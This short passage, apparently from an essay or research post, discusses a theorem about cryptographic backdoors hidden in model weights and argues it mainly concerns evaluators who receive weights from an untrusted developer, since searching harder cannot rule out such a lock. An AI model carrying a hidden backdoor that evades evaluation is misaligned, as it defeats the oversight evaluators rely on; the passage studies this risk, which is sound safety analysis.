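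How much the theorem matters therefore depends on who trained the model. A developer who controlled the whole training process and didn't want to hide anything has little reason to expect a cryptographic lock, but an evaluator who receives only the weights from a developer they don't trust can't rule out a lock by searching harder.
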